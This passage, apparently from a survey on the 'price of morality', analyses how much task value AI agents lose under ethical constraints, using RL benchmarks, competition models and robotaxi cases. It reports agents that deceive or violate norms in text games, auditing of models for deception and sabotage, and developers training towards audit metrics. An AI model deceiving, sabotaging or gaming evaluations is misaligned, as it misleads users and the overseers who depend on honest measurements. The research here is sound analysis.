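For a utilitarian who can measure harm *H* in the same units as task value, the price also has a ceiling. Let $\pi_W$ be the policy with the highest value of $V - H$ from the start. Because the task-only optimum $\pi^*$ cannot have a better total,

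$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_W) \le H(\pi^*) - H(\pi_W)$$

The price is therefore never more than the harm avoided. If the utilitarian van loses five minutes by taking the ring road, keeping it off the school street must be worth at least five minutes of delay. This argument works only if delay and danger can be measured in a common unit, and Svegliato and colleagues doubt that one exists.

A deontologist may object to the baseline instead. Someone who decides not to rob a bank has not lost the money in the vault. In the same way, the minutes the van would have saved by driving past the school were never legitimately available, so giving them up is not a loss. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) describes a design that suits this view, in which ranked moral principles filter the system's options before it chooses among them. The price is always zero when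 measured against the best option that remains.

This reply is less convincing when a delay breaks a promise. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still counts, so the person owes the friend an apology. If the van's owner promised delivery within eight minutes, taking the ring road breaks that promise, and the customer has lost something whether or not the van was entitled to use the school street.

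Others object that fairness and dignity have no price. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) answers with the economist Steven Cheung's idea that customs and moral intuitions take the place of prices where setting a price would be impractical. The price of morality doesn't depend on that answer, because it measures the time lost and not the dignity protected. The marginal price is easier to misread as a valuation of the harm, but "2.4 minutes per penalty point" only describes how the roads and penalties are set up.

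An engineer may want to know the price of morality regardless of which moral theory is correct. If each outward trip takes 11 minutes instead of 6, a company needs up to 83% more vans to make the same number of deliveries per hour. It has to plan for those vans even if it never had a right to use the shorter route.

Knoks and Slavkovik question whether the measured price is a price of morality. They argue that a policy counts as moral only in relation to a moral standard, which in a learning agent would be a separate moral reward. Their example is an experiment in which Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The rewards behind the restrained policy mixed the game's own goals with penalties for eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

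Svegliato and colleagues avoid this mixing by keeping the moral principle out of the task reward, but a designer still decides what the principle contains. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that when designers stipulate a set of norms as moral, it is natural to call compliance "moral". On that reading, the price of morality is the price of obeying those norms, and the van's loss is more accurately called "the price of staying off the school street". Knoks and Slavkovik also prefer to treat an agent's achievement of its own goal as a non-moral value, which supports measuring task value separately but conflicts with the utilitarian view.

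### Picking the cheapest theory

Developers who see a published table of prices might be tempted to pick the theory with the lowest one. Svegliato and colleagues similarly warn that developers should not deliberately choose ethical systems because they are easy to implement. A theory that is easy to implement can also have a low price. In the merging experiment, the veil of ignorance took much less time to compute than the other two theories because it needs no model of how the car affects other drivers, and its price was zero wherever it had a solution.

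However, a developer can lower the price without changing theories. Loosening the tolerance brings the price of the driving duties down towards zero, and the developer can still say that its cars follow prima facie duties. Keeping prices secret wouldn't prevent this, because the developer can calculate them anyway. Publishing the whole curve makes it easier to detect, since outsiders can see how much harm the chosen tolerance permits and how little a stricter one would add to the price.

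Another safeguard is to take the choice of theory away from the developer. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that when stakeholders disagree, the system should be required to satisfy all of their moral frameworks. Adding a theory with a low price then cannot lower the overall start-state price, but each added theory makes it more likely that no policy satisfies them all.

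## Estimating the price in agents that learn

A planner can compute the price of morality exactly only if it has a model of the task that is small enough to solve. Many agents have no such model. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, collects rewards and gradually changes its policy to earn more. Training rarely finds the best policy, and nobody knows how far short the learned policy falls. Subtracting the reward of a constrained agent from that of an unconstrained one therefore gives only an estimate of the price.

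Let $e_0$ be the amount by which the unconstrained agent falls short of the task-only optimum, and $e_\rho$ the amount by which the constrained agent falls short of the constrained optimum. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{price} - e_0 + e_\rho$$

The gap is too large if the constrained agent is badly trained and too small if the baseline is. A badly trained baseline can even make the gap negative, although the true start-state price is never negative.

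### An example of estimation error

In the earlier example of the car on two roads, with a budget of 4 penalty points per trip, the task-only optimum saves 6.4 minutes per trip. The constrained optimum saves 5.4 minutes if the car may randomize, so the price is 1.0 minute. An analyst might train agents instead of solving the linear program.

| What happens in training | Minutes saved, unconstrained | Minutes saved, constrained | Points scored by the constrained agent | Measured gap |
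|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents find their optimum | 6.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| The constrained agent is too cautious | 6.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The constrained agent exceeds its budget | 6.4 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| The baseline learns poorly | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 | −0.4 |

The penalty points show the errors in the second and third rows, but not the one in the last row, where the constrained agent is perfect and the error comes from the baseline.

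Chance adds to the problem. A random seed fixes the random choices made during training, and the same algorithm can do well with one seed and badly with another. Suppose five unconstrained runs save 6.3, 6.2, 6.4, 4.9 and 6.2 minutes, and five constrained runs save 5.3, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 3.5. The averages are 6.0 and 4.9, so the estimated price is 1.1 minutes, close to the true price. But an analyst with only one run of each kind could have estimated a price anywhere from −0.5 to 2.9 minutes. Even with all ten runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about zero to two minutes.

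Several checks expose these errors:

- Train each agent several times with different seeds and report every result. Testing one trained agent on many trips shows how much the trips vary, but says nothing about the luck of training.
- Give both agents the same number of training steps and the same number of attempts at tuning. Then double the training for both. If the gap moves, at least one agent was still learning.
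- Report violations beside reward, as with the hand-edited rewards for the simulated car.
- Use the best policy from any run as the baseline, including the constrained runs, since no policy can beat the task-only optimum. Test the chosen policies on fresh trips, because the highest score in a batch is partly luck.
- Try both learning algorithms on a version of the task that is small enough to solve exactly.

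### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Early experiments on learning agents with ethical rules often used Pac-Man. Noothigattu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, gave the agent 10 points for each dot it ate and 500 for clearing the maze, and deducted 500 for running into a ghost and 1 for every step. A capsule let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time, at 200 points each, but the ethical constraint was not to eat them.

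The researchers trained one policy to maximise the score and a second, restrained policy from demonstrations of the desired play. For the restrained policy, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards that would explain the observed behaviour. A third component, the orchestrator, chose which policy to follow at every step. Knoks and Slavkovik report that the learned rewards put a weight of about −0.97 on eating a ghost, and that changing the orchestrator's trade-off setting made Pac-Man either avoid eating ghosts or score more points.

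The difference in score between those two settings is a poor estimate of the price. The orchestrator can only pick moves that one of its two policies would make, and the restrained policy depends on how the demonstrators played. If they took a slow route around the maze, the points lost because of that route would be wrongly attributed to the rule about ghosts.

Neufeld and colleagues (2021) instead added a "normative supervisor" to a trained agent. The supervisor represents the rules and the current state in a formal logic and uses a theorem prover to check whether the agent's actions comply. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) repeated the experiment with a different logic system. Its Pac-Man agent trained on 250 games and played 1,000 under supervision, all from the same initial state. A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat any ghost, while a "vegetarian" one may not eat the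 blue ghost.

In the smaller version of the game used in Neufeld (2022), *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the most Pac-Man can score without eating the ghost is 599, and eating it adds 200. In a perfect game, the rule therefore lowers the score by about 200 points out of 799, or 25%. If an experiment found a gap of 400, either the rule would also be making Pac-Man lose games or the training would be at fault. If a supervised agent still ate the ghost in half of its games, it would give up only about 100 points on average, and the measured price would be half the true price.

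Adding a rule after training can also inflate the gap, because the agent has never had a reason to learn another way to do the task. In an extreme case from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a delivery agent can cross a river by either of two bridges, and a person always stands on one of them. The agent first learned, without any rule, to deliver packages over the occupied bridge. A safety filter then stopped it from pushing the person off, but the agent kept trying to step onto the same bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When the filter was active during training, the agent learned to use the other bridge and made all 1,000 deliveries.

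The price of the rule, measured in completed deliveries, is zero, although the first result suggested that the rule prevented every delivery. The longer route may still take more time.

The same thesis describes another training artefact, which arose because each episode ended when the agent delivered the package. An agent that had also learned to rescue people walked around the delivery point when someone needed help, because delivering would have ended the episode before the rescue. A real delivery robot could drop off the package on the way to the rescue, so the time lost in the detour would be a product of the simulation's stopping rule.

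### The smallest ethical weight

Another approach is to put the ethics into the reward and make its weight just large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, find that weight in three steps:

1. Find every policy that is optimal for some positive weight on the ethical reward.
2. Pick out the policy with the highest ethical value and the one with the next highest.
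3. Calculate the weight at which their combined totals are equal, and choose a slightly larger one.

In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The task reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the pedestrian and +1 for using the bin. The method finds these policies:

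| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Weights for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignores the pedestrian | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the pedestrian | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 7 and above |

The price of being fully ethical is 4.67 − 0.59 = 4.08, or 87% of the task-only value. Most of this price comes from discounting. The discount factor is 0.7, and the task values in the table match a trip with three steps before arrival for the unethical policy and five for the ethical one. Without discounting, those trips would be worth 17 and 15, so the price would be 2, or 12%.

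The price also covers more than obeying a prohibition, because Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors count a policy as ethical only if it breaks no norm and does as much good as possible. Throwing the rubbish aside is permitted if it hits nobody, but using the bin is more praiseworthy. The regimented policy obeys the prohibition at a loss of 3.24, so at least 0.84 of the price comes from using the bin.

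The smallest weight, 7, is a different quantity. It comes only from the last two rows of the table:

$$w = \frac{1.43 - 0.59}{0.24 - 0.12} = 7$$

The weight is the task value lost per unit of ethical value gained in the final step from "regimented" to "ethical". For an agent that may randomize, it is the marginal price at the strictest possible requirement. It does not depend on the task-only optimum, so if the unethical policy were worth 3.00 instead of 4.67, the price would fall from 4.08 to 2.41 but the weight would still be 7. Doubling all the ethical rewards would halve the weight without changing the price.

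The weight puts an upper bound on the price, by the same argument as for a utilitarian who can measure harm in task units. The agent can't give up more than 7 times as much task value as the ethical value it gains, so the price here is at most 7 × 0.74 = 5.18. The true price is 4.08.

Like the price, the weight depends on which states are included. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applied the method to its delivery agent and found a smallest weight of 0.53 from the start state but 3.56 over all states. The higher figure comes from a state where the agent is about to deliver its package but has to turn back to rescue someone.

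Anyone who can calculate the smallest weight in this way has already solved the task, and can find the price by subtraction. The method is still useful for testing a learning algorithm, because the right answer is known in advance. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. In fewer than 1,500 episodes, its task value settled at 0.59, so the training error was close to zero. (One passage gives the weight as 0.71, but at that weight the unethical policy would be optimal, so this is probably a slip.)

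### Trolley problems in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* tests learning agents on 98 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. The agent tries to reach a goal square on a grid. On the way, it can pull levers that redirect trolleys, or push people, animals and robots onto the tracks.

The benchmark scores task performance and moral conduct separately. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for being hit, and loses a small amount for each step. The conduct score ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on a ranked list of norms, with weights that make the ranking close to lexicographic. With two norms, for instance, the weights are 200 and 1, so an agent that always obeys the first scores 0.995 even if it always breaks the second.

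The researchers compared four ways of training an agent, and also tested an agent that moved at random. Three of the four use PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table covers 14 combinations of scenario and norm list, with results averaged over three seeds.

| Agent | Range of moral scores | Combinations in which it beat the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward only | 0.019 to 0.520 | 2 of 14 |
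| PPO with a fixed moral penalty in the reward | 0.786 to 0.996 | 14 of 14 |
| PPO with a penalty that adjusts during training | 0.019 to 0.764 | 1 of 14 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.470 to 0.906 | 12 of 14 |
| Random | 0.051 to 0.955 | – |

The agent with the adjustable penalty was supposed to keep its moral cost at zero, but in 6 of the 14 combinations it had a lower moral score than the agent that received no moral signal. Because the agent with the penalty did not obey the constraint, the difference between its reward and the unconstrained agent's would not measure the price.

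The fixed penalty did best everywhere, which seems to contradict the case for keeping ethics out of the reward. But some of the difference in scores could come from the software. The researchers trained the task-only and fixed-penalty agents with one software library and the other two with another, and batch sizes and other settings also differed. Within each scenario, all the methods had the same number of training steps.

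The paper tabulates moral scores but not task rewards, so the price can't be calculated from its results. Its scoring rules do suggest how much the price would vary. An agent that can save people by pulling a lever a few steps off its route loses only the points deducted for those steps. An agent that has to throw itself in front of a trolley can lose about 200 points, 100 for being hit and 100 for never reaching the goal. The price also depends on the penalty per step, which the paper gives as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another. With a ten-step detour, the agent would lose 10 points at the higher penalty and 1 at the lower.

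MoralityGym's software already records the average task reward of each policy. An analyst could therefore estimate prices by rerunning the benchmark, starting with the agents whose moral scores show that they comply.

### Text games and policy shaping

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) and the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) also compare reward with ethics, in agents that act by reading and choosing text. MACHIAVELLI contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the agent picks an action from a list. Annotations record whether the action wins points and whether it involves deception, killing, stealing or other violations, so one playthrough produces both a game score and a count of violations.

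Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of these games to test a way of improving an agent's conduct after training. They trained an agent for each game to win as many points as possible. They also trained a separate classifier for each type of violation, which estimates how likely an action is to involve it. During play, they mixed the two sets of action probabilities:

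$$\pi(a) = (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\, P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

The original agent makes every choice when α is 0, and the classifier does when α is 1. Each shaped agent targeted one type of violation, and the figures below for shaped agents are averages across all the types. Points are a percentage of those available in the game, and violations are scaled so that a random agent scores 100.

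| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Ethical penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Shaped, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Shaped, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Shaped, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

At α = 0.5, the agent lost 14.1 points, or 47% of its score, and its violations fell by 38%. At α = 1, it scored no more than the random agent. Mujtaba et al. call this a necessary trade-off between reward and ethics.

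Their results show that much of the loss was avoidable. The second row shows an agent from the original benchmark with an "artificial conscience", which lowers the estimated value of harmful actions during training. It had about as many violations as the shaped agent with α at 0.2, but lost only 2.0 points, compared with 10.5 for the shaped agent. At this level of violations, at least 8.5 of the shaped agent's lost points came from the method rather than the ethical requirement.

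Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers steered the agent towards violations to see whether the method worked in reverse. With α at 0.2, this agent scored 19.3 points and 108 on violations, almost the same as the agent steered towards good conduct. If ethics were responsible for the lost points, the agent steered towards violations should have lost fewer. More likely, mixing in any other set of probabilities disrupts the agent's plans. This disruption also seems to explain most of the fall in total violations, since they fell from 162 whichever way the researchers steered.

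The method controls the violation it targets. With α at 0.8, the deception score was 71 for agents steered away from deception and 159 for those steered towards it. Averaged over all types of violation, agents steered away from wrongdoing kept 13.0 points and those steered towards it kept 14.4. This 1.4-point difference is small compared with the 15 or more points that each set of agents lost.

False alarms may account for part of the loss. The classifiers caught about 90% of real violations on average, but they also flagged many harmless actions. Scenes with killing, for example, are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. Each false alarm can steer the agent away from a harmless move that would have won points.

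The study also tested Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. It scored 12.8 points with ordinary instructions and 12.4 when told to behave morally, while its violations fell from 104 to 97. The 0.4-point loss is weak evidence of a low price, because even with ordinary instructions the model scored only 0.8 points more than the random agent, which scored 12.0. A much stronger player might lose far more points, or might find ways to win them without violations.

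The averages are uncertain. For the agent trained only for points, the mean trespassing score across the ten games was 197, with a standard deviation of 325, so a few games can dominate the mean. The researchers played each game ten times per agent but trained only one agent of each kind per game, so the effect of the training seed is unknown. Violations also add up over a playthrough, so an agent whose game ends early has fewer chances to commit them. It would be useful to report violations per decision as well.

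The exact price is the difference between the best possible score in a game and the best possible score under a stated limit on violations. The mixing weight α is not such a limit, because the researchers can only find out afterwards how many violations each value allows. The conscience agent's loss of 2.0 points is the better estimate of the price at about 106 violations, but it could be too high or too low because neither agent is known to be optimal. At a limit of zero, the price might be undefined in some games, because in some scenes every available action is a violation.

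## When a price becomes pressure to relax constraints

A price of morality, however accurate, does not show that a company would earn more by relaxing its constraints. Suppose a robotaxi company's trips take 15% longer because its cars obey an ethical constraint, roughly the price of a ban on high speed in the simulated city. Whether this puts the company under pressure depends on four further things:

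- Whether its rivals comply. If every company's cars are 15% slower, none of them loses customers to another.
- How strongly customers respond. Passengers may care more about the fare than about three extra minutes on a 20-minute ride.
- What violations cost, in fines, damages, lost permits and lost trust.
- Whether anyone notices. Nobody can punish a violation they don't know about, and a rival can't respond to a change it hasn't seen.

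Customers pay for whole trips, so the start-state price matters more here than the worst-state price. A large delay in a place that cars almost never reach will lose a company almost no business.

### Two robotaxi companies

In a hypothetical market, two companies each earn 100 a year in revenue. Compliance makes trips take 15% longer, and a company loses 0.5% of its revenue to a faster rival for each 1% of extra time. A company that complies alone therefore loses 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 to the other. The table gives the first company's revenue, then the second's.

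| | Second complies | Second relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| First complies | 100, 100 | 92.5, 107.5 |
| First relaxes | 107.5, 92.5 | 100, 100 |

Each company earns 7.5 more by relaxing its constraints, whatever the other does. But if both relax, neither gains any share.

Relaxing is no longer profitable once the expected penalty reaches 7.5, or 7.5% of revenue. The expected penalty is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the loss that follows. If it is between zero and 7.5, both companies relax and end up worse off than if they had complied. With an expected penalty of 3, for example, each keeps 97 instead of 100.

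If a regulator has a one-in-two chance each year of catching a company that relaxes its constraints, a loss of 15 is enough to deter the company. At one in ten the loss has to be 75, and at one in twenty it has to be 150, which the company may be unable to pay. The loss includes bookings lost through damaged trust as well as any fine. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, a fine of 10 and 20 in lost bookings would exactly cancel the gain.

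The threshold also depends on how customers behave and what it costs to serve them. If each 1% of extra time loses only 0.1% of revenue, the threshold falls to 1.5. If every 1 of extra revenue costs 0.60 to earn, relaxing alone adds only 3 to profit, so an expected penalty of 3 removes the incentive to relax.

A rule that binds both companies removes the relative loss if someone enforces it. Each company keeps its 100, but every trip still takes 15% longer, and the companies need up to 15% more cars to make the same number of trips. This absolute price would give even a monopolist a reason to relax the constraint. If the extra cars cost each company 4 a year, a company that relaxes alone gains 11.5 before running costs, so the expected penalty has to be at least that high to prevent it.

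A company can also relax part of a constraint, and then the marginal price matters. For the car on two roads, the first penalty point saves 2.4 minutes on road B, and later points save 1.0 minute each on road A. Suppose a saved minute is worth $0.20 to the company and each point costs it an expected $0.30. The company would then break the rule on B, where the time saved is worth $0.48 per point, but not on A, where it is worth only $0.20.

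Now suppose the companies can react to each other. The expected penalty is 2 a year, and both comply until one relaxes in secret. Its rival notices after three months and relaxes too. The first company gains 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 a year for those three months, or about 1.4. After that it is 2 a year worse off than if both had kept complying, which wipes out the gain in just over eight months. If the rival takes a year to notice, the gain is 5.5 and takes two years and nine months to wipe out. Relaxing is therefore more attractive when the rival is slow to notice, even if the penalty stays the same.

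### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Economists have studied similar incentives among AI developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of finishing first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the company in reaching AGI. This delay corresponds to the extra trip time in the robotaxi example.

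When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

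An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a company's payoff is −100 if there is a catastrophe and 20 if it wins the race. If the company stays out, its rivals' race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −10. If it joins, the risk rises to 12%, but it has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected payoff is then −12 + 0.88 × 0.25 × 20 = −7.6. The company expects a loss either way, but a smaller one if it joins.

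In this model, giving each competing company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical market size it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because companies put some of the extra resources into safety. A company that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach can also lead its rivals to slow down. That would not work in the robotaxi example, because the rival gained 7.5 from relaxing its constraints whether or not the other company relaxed its own. UChicago Harris adds that companies may want common rules for the same reason, so those that call for regulation may not be acting out of public spirit.

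### Releasing a product too early

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two companies that each decide when to release an AI product that might be unsafe. A company can release its product in the first of two periods, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and can then withdraw it. The two products tend to be safe or unsafe together because the companies use similar technology. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when the other joins.

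The simplest case has perfect tests, so that an early release reveals nothing a test would not. Let λ be the probability that a product is unsafe, *L* the company's liability, ρ the correlation between the products and *k* the first company's later market share. All amounts are multiples of the profit from a safe product in one period, and both periods count equally. The expected loss from releasing early and the gain from getting ahead are then

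$$\text{loss} = \lambda L - (1-\lambda), \qquad \text{gain} = (1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When the loss is positive, the companies together would earn most if both waited. But if the gain exceeds the loss, each releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. Between these two thresholds, each company prefers to match the other, because two early companies share the market and each bears only half of the loss. When both release early in this middle range, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by the fear of missing out.

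For example, let each product have a 55% chance of being unsafe, with a liability of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The loss from releasing early is 0.10.

| First company's later market share | Gain from getting ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | Both wait |
| 75% | 0.08 | Both wait or both release early |
| 90% | 0.13 | Both release early |

With a share of 90%, each company can expect to earn 0.24 over the two periods, although each would have earned 0.29 if both had waited. Raising the liability from 1 to 1.3 would make waiting the better choice regardless of what the other company did.

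Competition can also delay a release. When tests are weak and the products are very similar, each company would rather let the other go first and learn from the result. The companies together would earn more by releasing early, but Choi and colleagues show that social welfare is highest when neither does so, if the potential harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally. Competition makes no difference to early releases when a product is very likely to be unsafe. With a liability of 1, both companies wait once that probability is above about 73%, whether they compete or coordinate.

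The model also gives a rule for setting liability. A monopolist releases at the socially best time if its liability is *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to consumers. If the harm is 10 and the benefit 1.5, the right liability is 4. Making the company pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, since it doesn't receive the consumers' benefit. This rule is not enough for two competing companies, because each may still gain by getting ahead. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing first-mover advantages, encouraging more varied technology, and using direct regulation where those measures fall short.

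### More rivals, more pressure?

The models disagree about whether adding competitors increases the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists behind the AGI model, finds that a single developer is safer than two, but that two developers can be more reckless than any larger group. The least cautious developer determines the danger to everyone. With *N* equal competitors, the benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which falls from 0.25 for two to 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors. The result holds when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe.

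Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that whether labs race harder as more of them enter can depend on how each new lab affects the industry's total danger. If adding a lab leaves total danger unchanged at a given pace, each lab bears a smaller share of the danger it creates, and all of them race harder. If every new lab adds its own danger, each may devote less of its computing power to research as the field grows. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

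Gan also compares restraint by one lab with a rule for all of them. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. But the scenario isn't evidence that real labs are racing, because Gan assumes the racing speed and then sets the reward for arriving early to match it.

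A common rule can also shift competition to behavior the rule doesn't cover. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% if the labs also coordinated their speed. Robotaxi companies could similarly respond to a strict speeding rule by having their cars cut into smaller gaps in traffic.

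### When danger restrains rivals

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two selfish companies may hold back without regulation. Each can speed up or pause at any time. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced company is ahead of a safety threshold, which advances steadily. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and the companies cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. If it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves. If it is high, only pacing remains an equilibrium. Restraint becomes harder when companies can hide their progress for a while, as in the robotaxi example, where the rival took a year to notice.

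*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, it cancels out when each one decides whether to move first. A large enough liability that falls on the responsible company alone would make waiting worthwhile again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the shared danger by pausing until safety catches up, whereas a company that expects the same catastrophe whoever wins has no such reason to wait.

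Most harm from dangerous driving falls on particular people, and a court can often hold the driver or the company responsible. Liability is therefore a more practical deterrent for robotaxis than for a catastrophe that might leave no company able to pay.

### The argument that competition improves alignment

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has made AI models behave better. The pressure to release more capable models has also given companies a strong incentive to build tools that find and fix misbehaviour. One such tool is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model scores the results. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, with progress at Anthropic, Google and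 OpenAI.

The argument is plausible where customers want the safe behaviour anyway. Someone who pays for a coding assistant doesn't want it to sabotage the code or lie about whether it works. In such cases, the task-only optimum already meets much of the constraint, so that part has a price close to zero and competition rewards compliance.

But the scores don't show that competition caused the improvement. All these companies were competing, so there is no comparison group, and researchers' own concern about safety could have produced the same trend. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market. The article also began with a worry that companies would skimp on testing, and the score doesn't measure how long a company tested its model. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, describes the audit as a metric to "hill-climb on", but a developer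 who trains towards a metric may improve the score more than the behaviour.

Rare catastrophes are a harder case because much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition is driving a race to the bottom on these risks. It cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. Choi and colleagues quote a former Anthropic safety researcher who wrote in February 2026 about constant pressure to "set aside what matters most". Neither example proves that competition was the cause. The insurance paper proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks, arguing that insurers would require minimum precautions and don't have to choose between safety research and faster products.

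Rinehart accepts that the trend in scores may not continue as models become much more capable. The 2025 evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that companies can improve measurable behaviour while they compete.

### Tesla and Waymo

In October 2025 Tesla brought back a speed profile called "Mad Max" for Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, changes lanes and parks under a driver's supervision. In this profile, the car drives faster and changes lanes more often than in Tesla's other settings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked the company for information about it.

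That month NHTSA also opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), the regulator was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes, which injured 23 people. NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk.

A later complaint resembles the example of the van and the school. On 12 October, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla Robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA estimated the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and was still considering whether to investigate.

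Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has also moved away from very cautious driving, towards a style it calls "confidently assertive".

These changes are public, but the companies' motives are less clear. Tesla may have wanted to please owners who found the other settings slow, and Waymo may have wanted to stop its cars from holding up traffic. Competition with each other or with human drivers is a reasonable guess, but the timing and the names of the settings don't prove it. Internal documents comparing trip times with a rival's would be better evidence, as would a change made soon after a company lost passengers to a faster service.

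Violations may also cost the companies different amounts. A Tesla owner who supervises the car and picks a fast profile may have to pay the speeding fine, while Tesla keeps the revenue from the sale. A company that operates its own driverless taxis has no driver to share the blame, so it is likely to bear more of the penalty. Tesla's Robotaxi service puts it closer to Waymo's position.

More assertive driving can also be safer. A car that hesitates at a junction is hard for other drivers to predict, and they may brake late or swerve around it. In the merging simulations by Mustafa and colleagues, the only planner that never crashed also merged faster than the planner that did not account for its influence on other drivers. If Waymo's cars used to hesitate like this, they were losing more time than safety required, and the new style could shorten trips without relaxing any constraint.

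This defence is weaker for speeding. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 35 mph on a 25 mph street needs almost twice the braking distance it would need at the limit. A regulator could distinguish better driving from a relaxed constraint by comparing trip times, crashes and violations per mile on the same roads before and after the change. If trips became faster with no rise in crashes or violations, the old style was probably just inefficient. If violations also rose, the company gained at least some of its speed by relaxing the constraint.

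## Experiments in which AI agents compete

In the example of the two robotaxi companies and the economic models in the previous section, a competitor is assumed to break a constraint when doing so earns it more reward. Experiments with language models show that this assumption can fail. In one simulated market, sellers passed up most of the money they could have made by lying. In another, agents kept posting harmful jokes even though the jokes lowered their earnings. An agent's gain from violation (the extra reward it can earn by breaking a constraint) therefore may not predict its tendency to violate (how often it breaks one).

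If an agent plays as well as possible both with and without the constraint, the price of morality is what it gains by violating the constraint. Its tendency to violate the constraint is a separate quantity.

### Training models to win an audience

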